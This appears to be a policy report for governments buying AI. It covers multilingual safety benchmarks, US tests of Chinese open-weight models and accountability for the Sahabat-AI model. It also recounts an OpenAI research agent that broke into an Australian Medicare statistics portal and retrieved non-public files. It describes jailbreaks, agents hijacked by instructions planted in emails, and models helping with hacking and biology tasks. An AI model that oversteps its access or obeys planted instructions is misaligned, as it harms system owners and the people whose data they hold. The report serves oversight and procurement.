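A model can deliberately refuse only a request it understands, and developers do most of their safety work in English. The Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective when people mix languages or write in languages other than English, particularly those with little training text.

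Kenya took part in one of the broadest tests, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. Safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Kenya and seven other members of an international network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Swahili and Malay. They gave each model up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

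Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results, but a gap of that size can mean many more unacceptable answers. For example, if a model answered acceptably 90 times in 100 in English and 78 times in Malay, its unacceptable answers would more than double, from 10 to 22. In some languages, including Swahili and Malay, the models sometimes gave a warning but still provided part of the harmful instructions.

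The testers generally ran each prompt once and had few reviewers per language. They also tested fairly small open-weight models, so their results are only a rough guide to what a ministry gets from OpenAI or Anthropic today.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) included models from both companies in a test in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers used a language model to write scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, such as local disputes over politics or healthcare, and to write two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and reviewed the machine translations. This produced about 2,000 requests per language, and the researchers kept roughly half for testing.

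Guardrail models, separate programs that read each request and block harmful ones, performed worst. The researchers scored them with F1, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms; a perfect score is 100 percent. Nearly half scored 53.1 percent or less in the African languages. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests, random guessing would score about 50 percent. A ministry that added one of these guardrails to a Hausa chatbot would get little protection from it.

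The researchers also found that models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answers were too poor to be useful. This safety is fragile, since a developer that improves a model's Yoruba may also make its harmful answers more useful. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) contains the same warning. Several older models refused far less often in Yoruba than in English, and some of the apparent safety came from poor comprehension. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests well and still resisted most attacks, so developers do not have to choose between comprehension and safety.

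Tests in Southeast Asia found similar gaps. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which contains 21,640 samples in eight languages, found that even leading models and guardrails did worse on Southeast Asian texts than on English ones. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models with 1,954 malicious prompts in Thai. Closed models were generally safer than open ones, but harmful requests that drew on Thai culture succeeded more often than general requests in Thai. A test translated from English would miss this, because it would be unlikely to include local rumours or insults that only Thais recognise.

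Local developers have started to fill the gap. Azime and colleagues used their African data to train guardrails that are competitive with models up to 30 times larger. *SEA-Guard* (2026) introduces a similar safeguard for eight Southeast Asian languages that is small enough to run on a modest government server, but it leaves out Khmer and Lao because of a lack of tests in those languages. The African data doesn't include Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, where Anthropic is helping to put Claude into public services. Rwanda's government could ask Anthropic for safety results in Kinyarwanda before opening any such service to the public.

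### Tests of Chinese open-weight models

A government that wants to keep its data off foreign servers will probably consider an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested several. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. When testers used a common method of getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the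 material they were working on. A ministry's assistant could, for example, read a hostile email and follow its instructions to send out officials' passwords.

The centre has an interest in such results because the same department promotes American AI exports. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results, he said "American AI dominates". But the centre also publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation covered ability and price and contained no results on safeguards, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed the earlier weaknesses.

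Later Chinese models did better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Beijing company's model refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models. But it refused none of the tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own.

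The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks in a separate test by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 is compatible with the earlier test, because a model can turn down a request that announces a criminal purpose and still help with the same work when the user describes it neutrally.

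Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had similar gaps in its safeguards. British and American testers report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards did not stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten tries, it completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders.

Political bias varies by language. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, its answers matched about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These results should reassure a Latin American ministry more than a Malaysian school that teaches in Chinese. They don't show how the model would answer in other languages, such as Malay or Swahili.

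The centre ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights, much as a ministry would. Its results measure how easily someone can misuse the model by typing requests. Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model, so a buyer can't count on it refusing more than it did in the tests. This applies to American open-weight models as well. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists the responsibilities of an organisation that runs such a model: access controls, logs, monitoring, testing and enforcement of its own rules.

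Chinese developers take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks in August to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Such work can improve the version people download, but once the weights are released, Z.ai cannot recall them or see who is using them.

### Who answers for Sahabat-AI

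Sahabat-AI is a family of open-weight models for Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese and Sundanese. Two Indonesian companies, the technology group GoTo and the telephone operator Indosat, launched it in November 2024. Like many national models, it builds on models developed by others. One early version started from Google's Gemma 2, which AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, had trained further on Southeast Asian text. The Indonesian team then adapted that model to Indonesian languages and trained it to follow instructions.

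In the notes published with that version, the Indonesian team warns that it has not aligned the model for safety. It tells developers to do their own safety training and disclaims liability for harm. Later versions may be safer, but it is common for models to be released without safety alignment, usually with a less clear warning.

Suppose an Indonesian ministry uses this version in a public health chatbot, and the chatbot gives someone dangerous advice in Javanese. Google, AI Singapore and the Indonesian companies all helped develop the model, but none of them runs the chatbot. Google tested Gemma 2 but not this version. Its licence forbids harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the restrictions, but Google cannot see the ministry's conversations. AI Singapore and the Indonesian companies changed the model, and further training can unintentionally weaken refusals.

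The ministry is the only organisation left that can test the finished service, keep its records and switch it off. It should probably also answer to the public for the result, since it chose to offer medical advice through a model whose makers had warned about safety. It would be better for the ministry to pay the Indonesian companies for safety training and tests in each language and make them contractually responsible for the results, because calling a model national does not determine who does this work.

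Sahabat-AI still lets Indonesia's engineers open the model, find out why it fails in Javanese and correct it themselves. With a hosted American model, they would have to wait for the company to make Javanese a priority.

### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system, and the government did not learn of it for almost three months, even though Australia is rich, has its own AI safety institute and is allied with the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament.

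| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
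| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, the agent got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. OpenAI discovered the breach only in a later review of billions of agent runs.

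OpenAI then took about a month after documenting the breach to email the agency. It used an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government disclosed the breach publicly on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He was right about OpenAI, but his own government added more than a week to the delay.

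None of the safeguards for customers would have prevented this. The agent lacked the usual protections of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI was running it internally, so there was no customer to suspend. The agent could reach Australia's portal whether or not Australia had bought anything from OpenAI. Any government with a website faces the same risk, including one that buys AI only from Chinese suppliers.

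A government can prepare cheaply for the next such email by publishing a security address that staff watch around the clock and giving developers the name of a national contact. Services Australia ran a security centre day and night but checked its public inbox only once a day. Australia now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Whom developers must tell

Laws in California and New York require large frontier developers to report serious incidents to state authorities, but not to foreign customers or to foreign governments whose systems their models have entered. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for a report, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Both laws also require these developers to publish safety frameworks.

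California's emergency reporting rule comes closest to reaching buyers abroad. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. A foreign agency might qualify, but the law does not require the developer to alert one.

The Medicare breach may not have required a report even in California, because a break-in that injured nobody probably falls outside the state's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in ways that make such a catastrophe more likely.

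Foreign buyers still benefit indirectly, because they can read the published frameworks and California's attorney general can penalise a company that breaks the state's law. But the frameworks concern severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and are not designed to assess whether a chatbot gives Kenyan mothers sound advice in Swahili. Only the state can enforce the law, so a Kenyan ministry harmed by a violation would depend on California to act.

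The buying country's privacy law may be more useful. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, a company that handles personal data for a ministry must tell the ministry about a breach, within 48 hours where reasonably practicable. The ministry then has 72 hours to tell the data commissioner. The company's duty can apply even if it is foreign, as long as it processes data about people in Kenya. But the duty does not cover a break-in that exposes no personal data, and the commissioner would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no Kenyan office. A notice clause in the contract would give the ministry its own legal claim against the company and could cover every kind of security incident.

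### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) names the models as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and describes a ban on global access, while Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026) describes an order to restrict foreign access. On either account, foreign customers lost access to both models.

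For a teacher who uses an AI tool to plan lessons, 19 days with an older model would be a minor nuisance, but a public service that depended on one of the withdrawn models would have had to switch models or stop operating. The order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so its other models were an obvious substitute, though developers would still have needed to test them before using them to answer the public's questions.

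The cause matters as much as the length. Foreign customers had not broken Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic had not chosen to stop serving them.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while the American models were unavailable. An export order cannot take back a model that a ministry has already downloaded, so a government that now wants a dependable supply has a reason to prefer one like GLM-5.2. But it would lose the developer's monitoring and much of the developer's protection against misuse. Washington restricted the American models because of their hacking abilities, and the order would work against that purpose if it moved buyers to models that refuse fewer hacking tasks.

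### Minimum standard or foreign rule

Developers' rules can serve as a minimum safeguard where local law is weak, as in the 11 African countries in the 2026 surveillance study. Anthropic's ban on tracking people applies there from the first day of use, without requiring parliament to pass a law, a regulator to find staff or a citizen to go to court. If a junior official tries to use Claude to follow a former girlfriend, Claude may refuse, and his ministry may get a warning.

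The opposing view is that these are private rules that a foreign company writes, interprets and changes. OpenAI announced its latest changes on 21 October and applied them 30 days later, and no buyer's parliament had a role. OpenAI also decides which police forces to approve, and a citizen may never learn that it approved hers. The rules also give a government no assurance of continued service, as the June order showed. A ministry that relies on Anthropic's rules depends on a company that must obey the US government. Recto, the Philippine senator, had a similar fear about depending on a company under Chinese authority.

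The effect of a developer's safety rules depends largely on what the buyer's government wants. If ministers want officials to behave well but lack the law or the staff to check, the developer's refusals and monitoring help. If ministers want to track opponents, they can ask for an exception, buy a camera system, or download an open-weight model and run it out of the developer's sight. The rules then make one supplier's product less useful for repression, but other products remain available. Refusing to supply the most capable hosted models still has some value, because they could make repression much cheaper.

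The case for a minimum standard is therefore sound for everyday misuse of hosted models in languages the models handle well. It is weak for surveillance by a determined government, and it fails for cameras. A buyer can strengthen the standard by writing the protections it values, such as human review of benefit decisions, into its own contract and law. Its courts could then enforce them when the developer will not, and the buyer would keep them after changing supplier.
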